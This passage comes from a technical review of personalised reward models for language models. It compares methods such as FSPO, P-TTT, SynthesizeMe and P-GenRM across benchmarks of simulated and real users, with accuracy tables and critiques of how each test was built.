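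Adaptation is fast with any of these methods. According to Lee and colleagues, PReF, LoRe and PAL take 83 to 114 milliseconds to fit a user's weights, while VPL and VRF take less than one millisecond because they only run the encoder and need no fitting. These times exclude the time the backbone takes to process the choices. The difference matters mainly to a service with many users. Adapting to a million users would take ten minutes with VPL or VRF and more than 30 hours with the slowest of the other three.

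### Past choices in the prompt

Developers can also put a user's earlier choices in the prompt and let the language model infer the rest. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, train a model to get better at this:

1. Pick a training user and put a few of that person's choices in the prompt, showing which response won each time.
2. Add another question for which the same user's preference is known.
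3. Train the model to make the preferred response to that question more probable, using DPO or a similar method called IPO.
4. Repeat with other users.

Because the users want different things, the model has to infer each user's preferences from the prompt. The result is a policy that personalises its own responses and has an implicit reward, as in DPO. Optionally, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

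Four yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and eight can distinguish at most 256. A new user supplies little data, but training needs choices from many people. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million choices by simulated users, including 1,500 personas for general questions. Short personas produced contradictory choices, such as a vegan cake in one answer and a steakhouse in another, so the researchers had GPT-4o add details to each persona until it implied consistent choices.

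FSPO was tested on new questions from unseen simulated users, with a language model as the judge. Its responses beat those of the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the written description. The original model reached 90.9% when given the user's true persona. IPO alone reached 72.4%, so much of FSPO's lead may come from preference training in general.

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real people, who first made some choices and then compared responses to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's response 68% of the time over the original model's, and 72% of the time over that of a model fine-tuned on responses from the same data. As in the PReF study, no participant saw responses tailored to someone else.

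FSPO needs no separate training for a new user, but the model has to process that person's choices along with every new question.

### Network weights adjusted for each user

A reward model can fail to use the labels that show which responses a user preferred in past choices. Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models with four past choices in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the history described someone who would prefer the other response in the test pair. After the swap, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Instructions to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

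The models did use the past choices to some extent. For the two simulated users, including them raised training accuracy from about 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. The backbones had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 100 users, so a larger model with more varied training users, such as FSPO, may be less affected.

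An alternative is to change the reward model's weights for each user. Ordinary fine-tuning on four choices is slow and can easily overfit. Meta-learning searches for starting weights that adapt well. During training, the model adapts to some of a user's choices, predicts others, and adjusts the starting weights to improve those predictions. Meta reward modelling (MRM), a 2026 method, applies this idea to a user's weights on shared components.

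Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which replaces the fine-tuning steps with a direct formula. For each past pair i, the network records its internal representations of the chosen response, k_i⁺, and the rejected one, k_i⁻. It then changes a weight matrix in selected layers from W₀ to

$$W_u = W_0+\eta\, v\sum_i \big(k_i^+-k_i^-\big)^{\top},$$

where v is a direction derived from the weights that produce the final score, and η sets the size of the change. New responses score higher if they resemble what the user chose and lower if they resemble what the user rejected. If the chosen response was (1, 0), the rejected one (0, 1) and a new one is (0.8, 0.3), the new score rises in proportion to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Swapping the labels turns this into −0.5. Wang and colleagues proved this exact reversal for a network with one adapted block. In their experiments,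 swapping labels changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions, compared with 14% when the choices were in the prompt.

The table gives accuracy with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 backbone and four past choices.

| Method | Two simulated users | Four simulated users | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
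| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

These results show that P-TTT can learn from four choices, but not how well it works for unseen users. In the first two columns, the same simulated users appear in training and testing. The PersonalLLM test has 20 unseen users, but its score combines them with 100 users from the training data. The shared model scores 48.8% on this test and 90.5% in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which shows that the two teams built very different tests from the same dataset.

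P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the user's choices in its prompt, because it no longer needs those choices after adjusting its weights. It was 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

### Written personas and scoring criteria

A language model can also put what it infers about a user into words, which the user can read and correct. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, do this with 5 to 15 choices per person:

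1. A language model guesses which response the user preferred in each pair and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess.
2. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the choices and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices, held back for checking.
3. The model writes a persona based on these explanations.
4. A similar search picks the most informative past choices, which go into the judge's prompt with the persona.

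This method takes many model calls for each new user but no training. To test it, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the choices of 854 real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept pairs of responses on which five AI judges tended to disagree, and put different users in the training and test sets.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena (margin of error about four points) and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM (about one point). With a 70-billion-parameter judge, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Giving the larger judge only the selected past choices worked just as well (62.0% and 57.8%), and giving it only the persona did not help, so the readable persona may not be what improves the predictions.

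*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoning reward model to write the user's persona and the scoring criteria. The model first learns to imitate analyses by OpenAI's o3, then trains with GRPO. A correct verdict earns 1 point, and the analysis earns up to 0.5 more for covering the user's stated preferences. The last stage of training adds harder pairs.

In use, P-GenRM reads three of the user's past choices and writes new criteria for each request. In one example, a user's criteria included 10% for creativity and depth when the user asked for music recommendations, and 15% for philosophical openness when the same user asked about moral responsibility.

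Zhang and colleagues compared it with scalar reward models trained on the benchmark's data, with and without SynthesizeMe's prompts.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | PRISM, 8 billion | PRISM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scalar model | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Scalar model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM, one judgement | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
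| P-GenRM, extra computation | 75.9% | – | 68.1% | – |

The 2.31% improvement the paper reports is P-GenRM's average lead, in percentage points, over the scalar model with SynthesizeMe across the four columns when P-GenRM makes a single judgement per pair. Extra computation at the time of use adds about 3 points (3.2 on Chatbot Arena and 2.7 on PRISM), but Zhang and colleagues measured this gain only for the 8-billion-parameter model. They averaged 16 judgements based on the user's own choices and added the average of eight based on the choices of similar users.

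The similar users may contribute little to accuracy. Averaging 32 judgements based only on the user's own choices gave accuracies of 75.6% and 67.7%, within the margin of error of the best result. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy below that of a single judgement.

P-GenRM also needs several past choices from a user to work well. On Chatbot Arena, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With fewer than three, it did worse than the shared scalar model. The whole test took about 14 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors with single judgements and 23 minutes with the extra computation.

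The people in these tests were real, but Zhang and colleagues do not state whether P-GenRM's training data excluded them. Their explicit test of new users is weaker. Six language models answered questions that people had posted online, and three AI judges, two of which were also among the six models, scored the answers against each person's stated needs. The total scores gave the reference rankings of the six models. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.619 for a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Each correlation compares two rankings of only six models, so this gap of 0.019 is the smallest possible difference between averages over the three subject areas.

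*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of the user's own writing instead of past choices. The model reads one sample, analyses its style and scores how closely each response matches it. Training follows the same two stages as RM-R1, imitation and then reinforcement learning, with about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors.

On pairs from five unseen authors, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the better match about 94% of the time. The same model scored about 77% before training, and a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 94%. On kinds of text absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs, the trained model scored 92%.

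Li and colleagues built the preference pairs themselves, and the real writers whose work they used never chose between the responses. The preferred text was either another piece by the same author or a lightly reworded sample, and the rejected text came from a different author or a language model. The test therefore measures how well the model recognises a writing style. That is useful for drafting emails in someone's voice, but a person who writes long, formal emails may still want short, casual answers.

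## What comparisons show about unseen users

Most results in the previous section come from teams testing their own methods. Other teams have run many methods on the same data, and personalisation often does worse in these comparisons, especially with real people.

Judging responses for a new user involves working out what the person wants and then applying it. Some tests require both steps, while others describe the person's wishes in the prompt, so the model mainly has to apply them. The tests also differ in whether real people made the choices that the model has to predict.

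### Eight methods on the same users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users whose tastes in expertise, detail and style conflict by design. PersonalLLM has eight users, each simulated by an existing reward model. TL;DR has five real users, the annotators who compared the most summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets, which have 35,000 to 100,000 pairs.

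| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| One shared model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

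Personalized RM trains one network on all users' choices and learns a vector for each user. It beat separate models by two to six points, which Dong and colleagues attribute to sharing data across users. The advantage requires a lot of data. With only 1,000 pairs from P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and Personalized RM 55%.

For the real annotators, Personalized RM was only three points better than a reward model that had never seen their choices, and separate models were three points worse than it. On 49% of the TL;DR pairs, at least one of the five annotators chose differently from the others. But people also contradict themselves. Two annotators with identical tastes who each make mistakes on 15% of pairs would disagree on about 26% of them, and no personalised model could predict those disagreements. Simulated users always answer consistently, so a model can in principle learn all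 of their differences.

The benefit also varies between users, which the averages don't show. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, Personalized RM 57%, a separate model 71% and GPO 81%. But GPO fell below 50% for two other users. VPL had the same accuracy as the shared model for all eight users, so either it made no use of their data or the table contains a copying error.

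**New users.** Personalized RM has no vector for a person it hasn't trained on. GPO (group preference optimisation, unrelated to GRPO) can adapt to a new person without further training. It uses a small network, trained on many users, to predict a person's other choices from numerical summaries of a few. In a test with new PersonalLLM users, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 choices per person and 85% with 100, which equals the accuracy of a model trained on about 100,000 of the person's own pairs. The shared model scored 74%, and fine-tuning it on the new user's choices lowered this to between 71% and 73%. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%.

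Dong and colleagues ran this test only with simulated users. On TL;DR, GPO did worse than the shared model even for annotators in its training data, so its fast adaptation may not carry over to real people.

### Does personalisation make a reward model less safe?

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. They took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, trained it further on each dataset and tested it again. The drops were largest after training on P-SOUPS.

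| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| One model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| One shared model | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 74% |

The shared model, which involves no personalisation, lost more than twice as much on safety as the separate models and almost four times as much on reasoning. Further training on this dataset therefore seems to have caused these losses, and separating the users reduced them, possibly because the shared model had to learn from contradictory labels. After training on TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing on safety or reasoning, while the shared model lost five points on safety. Developers should repeat their safety tests after any further training, whether or not it is personalised.

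### Real people who were not in the training data

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested several methods from the previous section on users they had left out of the main training. Each reward model could adapt to some of a new user's choices before predicting the rest.

| Reward model | TL;DR, 31 new users | PRISM, 139 new users |
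|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 73.7% | 64.5% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% |

PAL and LoRe clearly helped on TL;DR. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version of this dataset as simple and binary, for one style or another. This may be why the scores are so much higher than those of Dong and colleagues. Each new user also had 100 choices.

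On PRISM, no method beat the shared model. The new users had made 14.5 choices each on average, and the researchers needed some of those for testing. A second version of LoRe, which updates the components and the users' weights in turn, reached 60.3%. In the earlier PRISM comparison by VRF's developers, LoRe and VPL also did worse than a shared model.

Rezk and colleagues suggest why published results looked better. PReF's developers had replaced the human choices in PRISM with choices by GPT-4o-mini, giving exactly 50 simulated users for every set of responses. LoRe's released code does not reproduce its published PRISM results because of a problem in how it prepares the data. But the retests may also underestimate the methods. The reward models for PRISM had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the second version of LoRe did not start from the strong existing reward model that its developers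 had used.

### When the prompt describes the preference

*RMGAP* (2026) removes the need to study a user's history. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in style, for example in formality, length and technical detail. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. If the subject is armed robbery, the terse, formal response suits a request for a definition to use in legal documents, and the chatty one suits a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Every prompt also has two rewordings, which should not change the ranking.

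The table shows how often models picked the better of two responses, picked the best of four, and gave the same ranking for all three wordings. Guessing would score 50%, 25% and 0.2%.

| Model | Method | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | Prompted to rank the list | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
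| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted to rank the list | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Probability of "Yes" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | Prompted to rate one response | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The scalar model matched the accuracy of a language model almost 30 times its size and was far more consistent. The test exaggerates the difference in consistency, though. The researchers shuffled the responses before each listwise judgement, so the new order may have caused some of the changes in ranking, whereas order can't affect a scalar model's scores. The measure also counts a swap of the two worst responses as an inconsistency, even though it wouldn't affect best-of-N. Consistency also isn't useful without accuracy. A DPO-trained model with only 55% accuracy on pairs was about as consistent as the scalar model, and a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly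 consistent.

Pointwise judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. That probably explains why several of them scored below 50% on pairs.

None of the generative models in the table had received reward-model training like that of RM-R1 or J1. The result is a good reason not to replace a scalar model with a large language model that is only prompted to rank a list, but it is not evidence against trained reasoning reward models. Training could make those models more consistent, as it did for J1 when responses swapped places. A team that wants to use a prompted listwise judge could shuffle the list several times and combine the rankings, though this requires more model calls.

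**Human labels for fictional personas.** RMGAP's preferences come from language models, while those in *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) come from human annotators. The team expanded 20 real user profiles into a large set of fictional personas and selected 200. Some questions came from a persona's interests, and others were general questions matched to the persona. Nine annotators chose the response that best suited each persona and was most helpful, and the benchmark has 8,298 pairs. The model sees the persona's profile.

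| Model | Type | Questions written for the persona | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 77.2% | 83.2% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning language model | 77.7% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Language model | 75.2% | 80.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | Reasoning language model | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 70.3% | 78.3% |

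Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Models that reason at length had no general advantage, much as with the prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench. The two 32-billion-parameter models are the closest comparison because they come from the same pretrained Qwen model, and each scored higher on one kind of question. R1-Distill-Qwen wasn't trained as a judge, so this comparison also doesn't test trained reasoning reward models.

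On questions written for a persona, the largest scalar reward model scored within two points of the best language model, though Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with these questions. It fell behind mainly on the easy pairs, in which one response suited the persona and the other was generic or unsuitable. On the hard pairs, where the annotators agreed only moderately, its score of 70.2% was among the highest.

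Length may have helped models recognise the personalised responses. Tao and colleagues used another reward model, QRM, to score the responses for verbosity. The preferred response had the higher verbosity score in 84% of the easy pairs written for a persona, and in 70% of all pairs written for a persona. QRM's overall score was no better than its verbosity score at identifying the preferred response across all these pairs, with an accuracy of 70.3%.

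Annotators chose on behalf of fictional people, so the labels record what the annotators thought those people would like. Testing a model on these labels shows whether its predictions match common ideas about what, say, a nurse or a student wants, but individual nurses and students may want something else.

### When the user's profile is missing

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. In the main test, reward models saw the question and the two responses but nothing about the user. No model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. The table gives averages over the three.

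| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted language model | 74.6% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | Scalar | 70.9% |
| R3, 14 billion | Reasoning | 69.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 68.5% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion | Reasoning | 67.8% |

A model without the profile cannot adapt to the user, so the main test measures how often one person's needs coincide with what people want in general. For instance, someone with a problem at work may need advice on talking to a supervisor, and a model can predict that without information about the person. The responses also differed slightly in general quality. Human checkers rated the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Neither scalar nor reasoning models had a clear lead, but the test does not measure which kind adapts better.

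Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 to 99% when given the true criteria and the profile. Applying clearly stated criteria is evidently easy for a strong model, at least on responses that it wrote itself to meet or avoid those criteria. RMGAP's prompts are harder because they only describe a situation, and the model has to infer which style suits that situation.

Ma and colleagues also tested models with a profile made up of ten earlier questions and descriptions by the same user. Adding the profile directly to the prompt lowered the accuracy of existing reward models. The researchers then trained a planner, a separate model that turns the profile into criteria for the current question. With these criteria, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile.

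The researchers then trained personalised reward models on Chatbot Arena data, with and without user information, and tested them on the benchmark. The figures are again averages over the three subject areas.

| Method | 3 billion, without | 3 billion, with | 8 billion, without | 8 billion, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
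| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

User information raised the scores of GPO and VPL by 1 to 2.5 points with both backbones. It lowered PAL's score by about six points with one backbone and raised it by more than five with the other. Without user information, changing the backbone changed the Bradley–Terry model's score by 11 points, more than adding the profile changed any method's score. The best score with a profile was lower than the best score without one. The Bradley–Terry model received some profile text even in the "without" version, so the difference between its two scores may understate the effect of knowing the user.

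The benchmark is also a harsh test of methods that learn from a person's choices, because it has only one question per user and no past choices. The researchers had to rebuild several methods to run them. For example, PAL's weights came from a network that took the person's recent posts as input instead of past choices. Low scores for these rebuilt versions are weak evidence against the originals.

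### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

Rezk and colleagues also used the personalised reward models to steer a policy. Training a separate policy for each user would take too much compute, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the policy's most probable next tokens, adds a weighted reward to each one's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

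Pref-LaMP is a test built from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each pair, the researcher's own title counts as better than the title of a similar paper. The policy writes a title from an abstract by one of 126 new users, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. The table shows results for a Qwen 2.5 policy with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy on pairs | ROUGE-1 |
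|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 45.5 |
| One shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, second version | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random past choices in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Across all the methods, reward model accuracy had a slightly negative rank correlation with ROUGE-1 at every policy size. Two reward models 19 points apart in accuracy led to equally good titles, and two with the same accuracy led to titles that scored five points apart. For policies with 3 billion parameters or more, putting eight of the user's past choices in the prompt, without a reward model, worked best. Doing so did not improve ROUGE-1 for the smallest policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

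These results show that accuracy on pairs is not enough to choose a model for reward-guided decoding. They are less informative about other uses, since Rezk and colleagues did not test best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The shared model, LoRe and PReF scored so close to each other, and to no adaptation, that the rewards may hardly have changed the text. Reward-guided decoding also requires models that learned from complete responses to score unfinished ones at every step.

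Reward models rated the output they had guided much more favorably than ROUGE-1 did. The shared model scored its guided output above the unguided output 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. GenARM, a reward model designed for token-by-token guidance, scored its own guided output higher 99.8% of the time, even though ROUGE-1 had fallen slightly.

Ma, Gao and colleagues report a closer link between their benchmark and training results. They used each of six scalar reward models to choose the best of 16 responses and to train a small policy with PPO. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results, but with only six models, a correlation needs to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate model, an InternLM2 model with 1.8 billion parameters, gave the second-best results with both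 methods. They also ran PPO without a KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse on average than before training, as one would expect from reward over-optimisation.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied best-of-N in more detail in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. A Qwen 2.5 policy wrote 64 candidates for each prompt, with part of the user's history as context. The tasks ranged from writing headlines to explaining why a product suits someone. To find the largest possible gain, the researchers picked the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L, another word-overlap score, when compared with what the user had written. General reward models that saw the same history achieved at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

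The researchers then trained a much smaller ranker, with 1 to 30 million parameters. It computes a score from the hidden states that the policy has already produced for the question, the user's history and the response. For training, they generated 64 candidates per prompt and labelled each with its similarity to the user's own text. The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same candidates did better, but the largest ranker achieved 45 to 94% of the larger model's gain in about a ten-thousandth of the scoring time.

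Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses gave comparable results with the same ranker and data. The researchers credit the gains to the training candidates and the reuse of hidden states. This supports the earlier finding that the data usually matters more than the loss. They also report that the ranker matched six personalised methods on explanations of recommendations without preference labels.

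However, similarity to a user's own words is only a rough substitute for preference. It works better for headlines in a journalist's style than for advice, where people may want something they could not have written. The ranker had also been trained on word overlap, unlike the general reward models. Its lead held up on BLEU, a second overlap measure, but no users compared the responses.

### Pairwise, listwise and reasoning models on the same users

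None of these studies trains all three kinds of model on the same data and tests them on the same new users. The table shows how close each one comes.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Scalar models | Listwise methods | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Simulated users and five real annotators | Yes | No | No |
| Rezk and colleagues | Users' choices; real titles in Pref-LaMP | Yes | No | No |
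| *RMGAP* | Language models | Yes | Prompted judges only | No |
| Tao and colleagues | Annotators choosing for fictional personas | Yes | No | Prompted only |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Criteria for real users' questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Rethinking Personalized Generation* | Similarity to users' own texts | Yes | Listwise losses | No |

*Personalized RewardBench* tests scalar models and trained reasoning models on the same users. But these were existing models from different developers, with different backbones and training data, and none had been trained to use a profile. P-GenRM, from the previous section, was trained to use past choices and beat a personalised scalar model on PRISM, but it had extra training and may have been trained on the test users.

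PRISM, the main source of real people's choices in these comparisons, is also small for measuring differences between models. The 139 new users in the test by Rezk and colleagues made about 2,000 choices. Even if all of these were used for testing, and exactly one of two models was right on 20% of them, the models' accuracies would have to differ by about two points for the difference to be statistically significant. The real threshold is higher because adaptation uses up some of the choices and choices by the same person are not independent. The best personalised method in the VRF comparison was only 1.4 points ahead of the shared model.
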